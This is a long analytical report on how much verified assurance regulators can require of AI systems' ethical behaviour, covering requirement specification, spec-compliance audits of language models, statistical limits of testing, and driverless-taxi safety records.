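# How much verified assurance regulators can require of the ethical behaviour of AI systems

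## The question and the terms it depends on

Regulators approve many machines before the public may use them. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and the certificate is based on tests, calculations and records that the manufacturer supplies. An AI system that chooses its own actions can be mechanically sound and still do wrong. A care robot can tell an elderly man's daughter something he wanted kept private, or fetch an alcoholic another drink because he ordered it. A regulator may therefore want evidence of such a system's ethical conduct as well as its safety, and has to decide how strong that evidence must be.

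Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act within moral norms. Most work in the field has focused on which moral theory a machine should follow, such as whether it should add up harms and benefits or follow fixed duties. Proving that a machine keeps to the chosen theory is a separate problem. Philosophers, computer scientists and roboticists discussed this problem in May 2016 at a seminar in Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. *Engineering Moral Agents* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2016) lists among the seminar's topics how to formalise, validate and verify the "ethics" of a machine. Nine researchers then turned the discussions into a position paper, which is the source of this report's question.

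### How certain, and by what yardstick

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, start from the premise that any system operating in the real world will malfunction sooner or later, so perfect conduct cannot be guaranteed. The questions are then how certain people can be of the verified ethical behaviour of an AI system, and how they can limit the damage of a failure and learn from it. Charisi and colleagues use aircraft autopilot software as a benchmark, calling it the "gold standard" of safety. They ask whether this level of confidence, which might seem the minimum for AI systems, is too high a standard or even achievable.

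A standard is too high if meeting it would take more money, or delay benefits more, than a society will accept to avoid a given harm, but whether it is achievable depends on what evidence anyone can gather. A standard could therefore be right for driverless cars even if their makers had no way to show that the cars meet it.

Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure condition occur no more often than about once in a billion flight hours, a figure they derived from past accident rates. The seminar behind *Engineering Moral Machines* used a much looser standard. Fisher, List and colleagues write there that an autopilot counts as safe if it causes no accident in a "very high" number of cases, and they leave open how safe is "safe enough" for a machine that makes moral decisions.

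Charisi and colleagues have their own reservations about the comparison. An aircraft flies in a controlled and limited environment, within a strictly defined corridor, while a car shares the street with children and cyclists, and a home robot has to cope with whatever happens in the home. This difference affects whether the standard is achievable, because engineers can list the situations an autopilot will meet far more completely than those a car will. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that current approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards that are known beforehand and don't change while the system is in use. Those assumptions become doubtful in more complex environments, and even more doubtful when the system keeps learning.

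Aircraft accidents are also unusually severe, which is relevant to whether the standard is too high for anything else. A crash can kill hundreds of people at once, while a car carries only a few, and a miscalculation on the road need not kill anyone. Charisi and colleagues overstate this difference when they write that any malfunction in the air is certainly fatal for everyone on board. Fisher and colleagues mention a flight on which an engine exploded and the pilot landed safely.

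The measure is also doubtful. Charisi and colleagues describe autopilot safety first in accidents per mile flown and, a few lines later, in hours of operation per accident. The two measures can rank the same machines differently, since an airliner covers far more miles in an hour than a taxi. Neither accounts for how bad an accident is. Suppose one machine has an accident every million hours and kills 200 people each time, while another has an accident every 10,000 hours and kills one person each time. The second machine has a hundred times as many accidents per hour but causes half as many deaths. Charisi and colleagues therefore suggest also accounting for the severity of the damage and the number of people involved.

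Ethical conduct adds a difficulty that they do not raise at this point. A crash leaves visible evidence, but a breach of confidence or a small manipulation may go unnoticed, so measuring a rate of ethical failures requires some way of detecting them. Failures per decision is also a more natural measure than failures per hour, because a care robot may stand idle all night and then face several moral choices at breakfast.

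How much certainty is enough also depends on who needs it. Charisi and colleagues distinguish the engineers who build a system, the people who own or use it, and the regulators and insurers who are responsible for its place in society. Engineers want to know where the remaining faults are, while users want a machine that respects their own norms, within what law and society accept. Charisi and colleagues consider leaving the decision about acceptable risk to the regulator, the manufacturer or the user, as appropriate, provided that someone states clearly how far the checking went. Without that information, nobody can sensibly accept the risk of a system described only as "verified".

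### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are the ones people want met. Suppose a care robot has the rule "never enter the bathroom while someone is in it". Engineers might verify, even by mathematical proof, that the robot never breaks this rule. If the resident then falls in the shower, the robot will wait outside the door. This is a failure of validation, since the robot followed its rule but nobody wanted a rule without an exception for emergencies. Stated requirements can also differ from what people want for brakes and thermostats, but the gap is wider for ethics, because people disagree about the requirements and often discover what they want only when a case goes wrong.

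Assurance is the broader term. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard, defines it as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. People use the word both for the confidence and for the work that justifies it. Assurance always concerns a claim, so nobody can check a company's offer of "assurance" unless the company states the claim. For AI, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general top-level claim that, from first use to retirement, the system will do what it is meant to do and create no "unacceptable risks", provided that it stays within its "defined scope". This scope corresponds to the operating conditions, the range of situations in which a regulator approves the system and for which the evidence holds. Evidence about a taxi in dry, sunny streets gives little assurance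 about the same taxi in snow.

No test can determine what counts as "unacceptable" in that claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that is accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. Engineers can estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, but whether that risk is tolerable is a political and moral judgement.

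The remaining terms belong to the law and its institutions, and Fisher and colleagues define all three:

- A regulation is a rule, policy or law that a recognised authority lays down so that people design and operate systems safely.
- Certification is an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations that apply to it.
- A standard is a document, usually the work of a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance.

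Fisher and colleagues add that certification is a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Two regulators could therefore reach different decisions on the same evidence. Standards vary in how much they specify. Charisi and colleagues point out that BS 8611, a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots, identifies the issues on which designers have to make ethical decisions but does not prescribe the ethical requirements. A manufacturer that follows it still has to find those requirements elsewhere.

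### The claim and the confidence in it

Much confusion about how much assurance to require comes from mixing up the claimed failure rate of a system with the regulator's confidence in that claim. Suppose the maker of a care robot claims that, in private homes and with the current software, the robot breaks its ethical rules in fewer than one decision in 10,000. The regulator studies the evidence and is 95% confident that this claim is true.

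The figure of one in 10,000 is a limit on the robot's failure rate. A robot that makes 200 decisions a day and fails at exactly that rate would break a rule on average once every 50 days, or about seven times a year. The 95% describes how strongly the evidence supports the claim, not how often the robot behaves well. A robot that behaved well only 95% of the time would break a rule about ten times a day.

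The other 5% is the probability that the true failure rate is worse than claimed, but it doesn't indicate how much worse. In the extreme case, the robot breaks a rule at every decision if the claim is false. The regulator's expected failure rate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about one decision in 20, and almost all of that comes from the 5% doubt. This case is artificial, since early trials would expose such a robot, but it shows why a very low claimed failure rate may provide less assurance than it appears to when confidence in it is modest.

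A claim can contain a probability and still be true or false. For example, the robot's long-run failure rate either is below one in 10,000 or is not. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of some property, and may also limit the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming how engineers argue for safety, uses a claim of this form in a worked example. The claim gives a value for the system's probability of failure on demand, and the confidence in the claim is stated separately.

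The same person can hold many such pairs at once. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor is 75% confident, before any testing, that safety-critical software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. The analysis then tracks the assessor's confidence in a looser limit, one failure in 10,000 demands, as failure-free tests accumulate. Confidence in the looser limit must be at least as high as confidence in the stricter one, so a statement of confidence in the software needs to specify the limit.

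Each number also affects how much testing is needed. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of at most one in ten at 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 at the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, about a hundred times as many. The framework also requires evaluators to fix the tolerable rate before the test so that they cannot choose a limit afterwards to fit the result.

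A rule that high-risk systems need "more assurance" is therefore ambiguous. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) distinguishes between confidence in a stronger property, such as fewer faults and a lower probability of failure, and greater confidence in the same property. A regulator who wants one would make a serious mistake by writing a rule that delivers the other.

Companies that build the most capable AI models often don't state a rate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), it generally makes a yes-or-no claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Whoever decides on deployment must then ask how likely that claim is to be true.

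### Three systems as examples

How much verified assurance regulators can require depends on the kind of AI system, largely because systems differ in what an outsider can examine. Fisher, List and colleagues distinguish machines whose designers constrain them with explicit moral rules from machines that learn right conduct from examples. Explicit rules allow formal verification, at least in principle. For machines that learn from examples, they say only that someone should "somehow" test the moral behaviour before deployment.

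One example is a care robot that fetches food and drink, reminds its owner to take medicine and raises the alarm after a fall. Charisi and colleagues describe a design that would suit it, in which engineers give the decision-making program a ranked list of ethical principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components report which principles each available action would violate, and the program uses the ranking to pick the least unethical action. An inspector can read the rules and check the procedure that applies them, but has to judge separately whether the other components describe the situation correctly.

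In 2020 Fisher and colleagues called a driverless taxi summoned by phone a long-term vision, but companies have since put such taxis into public service. In 2017 Charisi and colleagues thought machine learning would probably be unsuitable for critical systems because it is a black box, yet these taxis depend on learned components to recognise what is around them. An inspector can read any driving rules the engineers wrote down and study the record of miles driven, but can judge the learned components mainly by how well they perform.

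A **general-purpose language-model agent** is a program built on a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text. It takes instructions in ordinary language and uses other software to carry out tasks such as answering email, paying bills or writing code. Its forerunner in the survey by Fisher and colleagues is the personal assistant, which then looked up the weather, set alarms and managed thermostats. They rated its potential harm as low to medium, but warned that an assistant able to move money or send messages in its user's name could do serious damage. An inspector can read the transcripts of what the agent did and the behaviour specification, if the developer has written one, but will not find inside the model a readable list of rules that produces its choices.

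## What a requirement to behave ethically can say

Verification compares a system with a requirement, so nobody can verify that a machine is "ethical" until someone has written down what that machine must do to count as ethical. "Respect the resident's privacy" is too vague. If a care robot tells a woman that her father has stopped taking his tablets, an inspector can't tell from that phrase whether the robot did wrong. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues still listed specifying such properties for ethical reasoning as an open problem.

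Charisi and colleagues name three groups who could set the ethical requirements. Regulators or standards bodies can set general rules with the help of experts, designers can build in a code that goes further without contradicting those rules, and users can add their own preferences. This division doesn't settle who prevails inside the home. Charisi and colleagues cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which people's answers depended on who owned the robot. A regulator therefore has to decide both what the requirements are and which of them a user may change. If "no alcohol" is a user setting, verification before sale can show only that the robot obeys the setting, whether it is on or off.

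### Outcomes, rules and reasoning

"Ethical behaviour" may refer to good results, conformity with rules or sound reasoning. A regulator who doesn't specify which is likely to receive evidence for whichever is easiest to show. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates a related distinction between four kinds of ethical machine, which the philosopher James Moor drew in 2006. An "ethical impact agent" is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An "implicit ethical agent" has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right amount. An "explicit ethical agent" can identify what matters ethically in a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A "full ethical agent", such as a normal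 adult human, also has consciousness and free will.

Moor thinks robot ethics should aim for explicit agents and leave full agents aside for now. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield sees a small step from ethical impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger one to explicit agents and a "huge gulf" before full agents.

Evidence about outcomes is a record of harms and benefits, which inspectors can collect without looking inside the machine. This evidence can miss faults that have not yet caused harm. Moor gives the example of a program that stores years as two digits. It compares dates correctly until the end of 1999 and wrongly from then on, so an inspector could not have found the fault from its spotless record in the 1990s.

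Showing that a machine conforms to rules requires a written list of the rules and a check, by proof or by testing, that the machine follows them. Showing that it reasons soundly is harder. Moor suggests comparing the machine's decisions with human judgments, or asking the machine to justify its decisions and assessing the justifications. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a later version of the same argument, he prefers justifications because people often disagree about the right decision. This approach suits a program that reasons from explicit principles better than it suits a language model, which can write a persuasive case for almost any choice. A regulator would need further evidence that the model's stated reasons produced the choice.

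Moor also distinguishes between being able to make a decision and being permitted to make it. A robot might be perfectly able to decide what a woman should eat next, but she could still justifiably want to decide for herself. Some requirements should therefore list decisions that the machine must leave to people, however well it would make them.

### Rules, cases and statistics

Whoever sets the requirement must also choose its form. Charisi and colleagues suggest formal rules, a set of example scenarios, or a "statistical envelope" around a large set of test cases, and find none clearly best.

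A formal rule states what the machine must do under given conditions. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system obeys such a rule, but they first have to give each term a single meaning. "Harm" in the rule then means whatever the programmers could define and the sensors could detect.

Example scenarios help where people agree on the verdict but can't state the principle behind it. Charisi and colleagues point to work by Anderson and Anderson in which each case pairs two actions, one more ethical than the other. Each action has whole-number scores for how far it involves features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. An inspector can present the cases to a machine and count how often it picks the better action. The requirement doesn't cover situations that resemble none of the cases. If the developer trained the machine on those same cases, a high score may show only that the machine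 has memorised them.

A statistical envelope limits how the machine may behave across many cases, perhaps randomly chosen ones. For instance, an envelope might allow an agent to disclose private information without permission in at most one conversation in 1,000. Some requirements can take only this form. No single decision shows that a hiring program favours men over women, so legally required bias audits compare rates between groups. A person or program must judge each case to check whether the machine stays within the envelope.

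One system may need all of these. The makers of a driverless taxi could write a formal rule for red lights, use judged cases for when to give way to a hesitant pedestrian, and set an envelope for how often the taxi brakes hard near cyclists.

### A care robot's rule in full

The most developed method for writing ethical requirements as formal rules is called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Sinem Getir Yaman, Radu Calinescu and others designed a small language for such rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

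First, a group that should include ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users chooses principles, such as respect for autonomy. They then look for something the robot can detect or do that can stand in for each principle. For autonomy they chose the user's assent, which the robot can ask for and recognise by voice. Finally, they write rules that connect events to responses.

One rule covers falls. Its basic form is "when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes", but if the user doesn't assent, the robot must not call emergency support for four minutes. Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

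Each rule looks reasonable alone, but they can conflict. Suppose a man falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot may not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the fire rule requires a call by 12:03, and the robot has to break one of the rules.

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds such conflicts automatically. It translates each rule into a mathematical notation that specifies exactly which sequences of events obey the rule, with an event named "tock" marking each step of the clock. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, then looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. It also reports a rule as redundant if obeying another rule always satisfies it.

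The tool doesn't determine which rule should give way. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban on calling from four minutes to one, so that an alarm after the fall always leaves the robot at least a minute in which to call. But this change also lets the robot override a refusal after one minute when there is no fire. An exception only for smoke alarms would have kept the four-minute ban for ordinary falls. Shortening the ban changes how much weight the man's refusal carries, so the people who wrote the rule need to approve it.

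SLEEC rules also cover only part of a system's conduct. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), they govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives. A robot could obey every rule about falls and fires while pursuing a goal it shouldn't have, such as selling products to its owner. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives the rules a precise logical form, therefore says that the system as a whole still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

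Developers can't copy rules of this kind out of the existing standards. BS 8611 leaves the ethical requirements open. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, sets out a "model process" for addressing ethical concerns during design. Two manufacturers could follow that process, consult different people and arrive at opposite rules about calling for help after a refusal. An inspector can confirm compliance with such a standard from records of meetings and decisions. Compliance is evidence that somebody considered the ethical questions carefully, but not evidence of how the robot will act.

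### Published specifications for language models

Developers of language models write behaviour specifications in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's document a "formal framework for model behavior", though it is not formal in the mathematical sense. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets customisation alter principles at the "guideline" level, but nothing above that level except where the law requires it.

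Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts two ways to guide a model: giving it clear rules and relying on its good judgment in context. It acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent in advance. They are also easier to audit, because an auditor can check a transcript against a clear rule but has to use judgment to decide whether a model showed good judgment.

Researchers have begun to measure how well models follow these documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models. For each statement in a specification, one model wrote test prompts, the audited model answered 20 of them, and a third model judged whether each answer complied. With each company's own model as the judge, Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Google's figure is less meaningful than it appears, because the specification used was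 a set of rules from 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow, which predates the Gemini models tested.

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested the company's models on 596 short conversations, each aimed at one clause of its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored every answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

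These percentages don't measure how often a model behaves ethically. In one test conversation, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, a user asks for three, and the model fails if it writes them. An overall score counts that failure as much as a failure to handle a dangerous situation. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the cases by importance or by how often each arises in use. The conversations also include no adversarial users, and none test the model as an agent carrying out tasks with other software, the use in which it can do the most direct damage.

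*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit, puts models under more pressure by using an automated auditor to press them over several turns. It tests them against 205 statements drawn from Anthropic's constitution and 197 from OpenAI's specification. Measured against Anthropic's document, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement under one method, but it doesn't show that Claude outperforms GPT-5.4 Thinking. The 13% failure rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking comes from OpenAI's own tests, which use a different document, different prompts and a different threshold for a breach.

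A regulator would learn more from a separate figure for each requirement. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report results for each behaviour in the specification or explain why they didn't evaluate it, and that they keep reporting after release.

### Whether judges agree on a breach

All these figures depend on someone's judgement of whether an answer complied. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full Model Spec and asked them to judge the same 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. The three judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

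In one dispute, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The text of the specification supports both readings.

The rule for settling disagreements between judges can matter more than the model under test. Zhang and colleagues looked at the scenarios on which OpenAI's models differed most from one another. The judges faulted all five models in 9.7% of these scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough.

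Human judges can disagree about how to rate the same answer. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated how far each of 100 answers endorsed limits on human rights, using a five-point scale. Their scores matched on only 56% of the answers, but were within one point on 95%. Judges would probably agree more often on a yes-or-no question about a narrowly defined breach.

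Some of the disagreement has little to do with morality. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), annotators had a full written definition that listed piracy as a covered harm. Three out of four still didn't flag a question about how to download a copyrighted film for free, apparently because they didn't think of piracy as a real crime. Better training might fix that. The method of combining labels also matters when people do the labelling. In *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, 13.6% of 660 items fell into one category when an adjudicator had the final say and 18.9% did when a majority of three annotators decided, a difference of 35 items.

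This limits how strong a claim such labels can support. The previous section imagined a care robot that breaks its ethical rules in fewer than one decision in 10,000. If two raters disagreed about one decision in ten, they would disagree about roughly 1,000 decisions for every breach. Ordinary decisions are probably much less contentious than test cases, which researchers often choose because they are hard. Even so, a regulator requiring a very low failure rate has to define a breach so narrowly that competent judges almost never disagree about whether one occurred. "Told a third party about a medical condition without recorded consent" might be narrow enough, but "was disrespectful" would be too broad.

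### Moral disagreement and a public minimum

Some people will think these difficulties go deeper than wording. They will argue that verification needs a requirement, and that any requirement is merely somebody's opinion because people disagree about what is right. Proving that a robot conforms to an opinion would not show whether the robot is ethical, so on this view the verification is meaningless.

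The premises are largely true. Charisi and colleagues concede that choosing principles for a machine means settling long-standing philosophical disputes "in an ad-hoc way". The choice also affects conduct. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten language models four different written constitutions and scored their answers to problems in medical ethics. Scores for beneficence (the duty to do the patient good) were high to begin with and hardly changed. Scores for autonomy (the patient's right to choose) and justice (the fair treatment of patients) changed most, so whoever wrote the constitution had the most influence over how the models handled these two principles.

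But the conclusion doesn't follow. A person who rejects a rule can still use proof that a machine obeys it to predict what the machine will do. And societies often set minimum standards of conduct without settling the philosophy behind them. Charisi and colleagues give the example of Germany's transport ministry, which announced that it would set a basic policy for driverless cars. The cars were to damage property rather than injure people, and were not to classify people by characteristics such as age or size. An inspector can check whether a car's software estimates age even if philosophers still disagree about whether a child's life should count for more than an old man's. A public authority can also defend its choice in a way that an engineer who picked a principle on their own cannot, because citizens can challenge the authority and change the policy.

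One weakness of the reply is that a minimum wins wide agreement most easily while it is vague. Nearly everyone accepts that a robot should respect its user's autonomy. But people disagree about whether a confused man is exercising autonomy when he refuses an ambulance, and a rule the robot can follow has to settle that question. Calinescu and colleagues accept that the people involved may never agree, and they regard cancelling the robot as a good result in that case. This seems too quick, because without the robot, a man who falls alone may have nobody to call for help, and the failure to agree would then harm him. A regulator could instead impose a rule for the disputed case, publish the reasons and set a date to review it.

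So the objection is decisive against certifying a robot as "ethical" without qualification, but much weaker against certifying that it meets a named public requirement under stated operating conditions. People who think the requirement is too weak then know where to direct their complaint.

### Perfect conformity to the wrong rule

Public agreement doesn't guarantee that a requirement is right. The care robot's rule about falls had a worse fault than its conflict with the fire rule. Its exception for users who don't assent also covers an unconscious man, who can't assent, so the robot must not call for help for four minutes. Nothing in the rule requires a call after that.

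Suppose robots of this design attend 200 falls in a year, and the person is unresponsive in ten of them. Verified robots would follow the rule every time and so leave the person without help in all ten cases. Less reliable robots that sometimes broke the rule by calling for help would have saved some of these people, and a human carer would have ignored the rule. Greater confidence that a robot follows the rule therefore makes this kind of harm more certain.

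Testing the robot against the written rule can't reveal the fault, because the robot passes. Calinescu and colleagues found it with LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that checks the whole set of rules against a separate list of things the robot must still be able to do and things it must never do. Calling an ambulance for an unresponsive person was part of the robot's purpose, but the tool showed that the rules allowed no sequence of events that included it. This check works only if somebody has put the relevant item on the list.

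Ahmed and colleagues found a similar fault in OpenAI's specification. One statement required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer a disclaimer and only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which can keep a person alive when the heart has stopped, and the judges marked them non-compliant. A developer who trained a model to score higher on that statement would teach it to withhold CPR instructions.

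Calinescu and colleagues repair the robot's rule by limiting the exception to users who are responsive as well as unwilling. The robot must now ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned perception system to recognise a reply. The repaired rule protects the unconscious man if that system works. But if a man is awake, dazed by a blow to the head and insisting that he is fine, the rule still bars the robot from calling for help for one minute and doesn't require a call after that.

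## How much confidence testing and operating experience can give

Even if people want a requirement and it is worded narrowly enough for judges to agree on what violates it, a regulator still has to find out how often the system violates it. The most direct evidence is a record of trials, from tests or ordinary use, and a short calculation shows the limit of what such a record can support.

### What a clean record supports

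If a care robot has the same probability p of breaking a rule at every decision, and its decisions are independent, the probability that it makes n decisions without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about 5%. For example, a robot with a failure rate of three in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a breach (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0496).

If the robot's true failure rate were 3/n or higher, a run of n decisions without a failure would happen at most about one time in 20. An inspector who sees such a run can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and R-BED's figure of 2,995 trials for a limit of one in 1,000 comes from the same calculation. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, the logarithm of 100. Extra confidence in the same limit thus takes relatively few more trials, while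 a limit ten times lower always takes ten times as many.

Strictly speaking, the 95% describes the inspector's method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in 20. But it can also describe the belief of someone with no other evidence. A person who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, and then sees n trials without a failure, ends up about 95% sure that the rate is below 3/n.

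| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials or hours needed (95% confidence) | If hours: one system running non-stop | If hours: 10,000 systems running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
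| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is the aviation figure for catastrophic failures. To meet it, aircraft makers rely mainly on how they design and check an aircraft, not on running it for 340,000 years.

The middle of the table is more encouraging for ethical requirements. A care robot that makes 200 decisions a day would need to run for 150 days without a breach to support a claim of fewer than one breach in 10,000 decisions, and 100 such robots would need a day and a half. To support a claim of fewer than one breach in a million decisions, 1,000 robots would need to run for 15 days without a breach.

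The record is still useful after a single breach, though the upper bound on the breach rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Undetected breaches are a bigger problem. If checkers notice only half of the robot's breaches, a clean record of n decisions supports a bound of 6/n. The inspector therefore needs to measure what share of breaches the checkers catch, perhaps by planting some.

### Why cleverer testing doesn't close the gap

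Engineers have tried to show very low failure rates without the enormous test times in the table. Two papers from 1993 explain why these attempts fail for most critical software.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is one failure in ten billion hours, which is stricter than the limit in the last row of the table. They calculated that testers would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

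Testers usually repair faults as they find them, so the gaps between failures lengthen. A "reliability growth model" uses those gaps to estimate how reliable the repaired program has become. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment. For the first program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

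Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures, and fixing each of them improves the program only slightly. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which testers can rule out only by running the program for a long time again.

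Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how likely a program is to keep running without failing, given its record so far. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program a 50% chance of a billion more.

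Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's record of producing reliable software adds less confidence to test results than people expect. If a method has succeeded on all of n previous projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes in 20 projects, that probability is 21/22, which leaves a one in 22 chance that the new product misses its target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

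Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. Three mediocre programs could make an excellent system this way if they failed independently, but in experiments they did not, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all the teams. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

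Butler and Finelli identify an exception that is important for ethical behaviour. The test times are so long because a flight computer handles about ten inputs a second and testers can't feed it inputs much faster. If a system instead receives one input a month in use, but testers can run one every tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because slow systems are not usually real-time systems, and because checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

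Many ethical decisions are rare in this way. A care robot may face a refusal of medical help only a few times a year, while a simulator can present thousands of refusals overnight. Checking the robot's responses then becomes the bottleneck. Showing that it breaches a rule in no more than one in a million such decisions requires three million decisions without a breach. If a person takes a minute to judge each one, that is 25 years of full-time work. An automatic judge would be far quicker, but its errors would have to be rarer than the breaches it is meant to detect.

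### The record of driverless taxis

Cars are a useful test of these limits because their failures are easy to see and a large fleet can drive many miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do so. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, uses a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles and arrives at about 300 million miles.

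Waymo, which runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives this comparison for several kinds of crash. The 95% intervals follow from Waymo's published figures if we treat the human rate as exactly known.

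| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |
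| Injury where vehicles met at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury where one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

These reductions are large, and chance can't explain them. The result is weakest for rear-end crashes, which a driver can do less to prevent when the other car is behind. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

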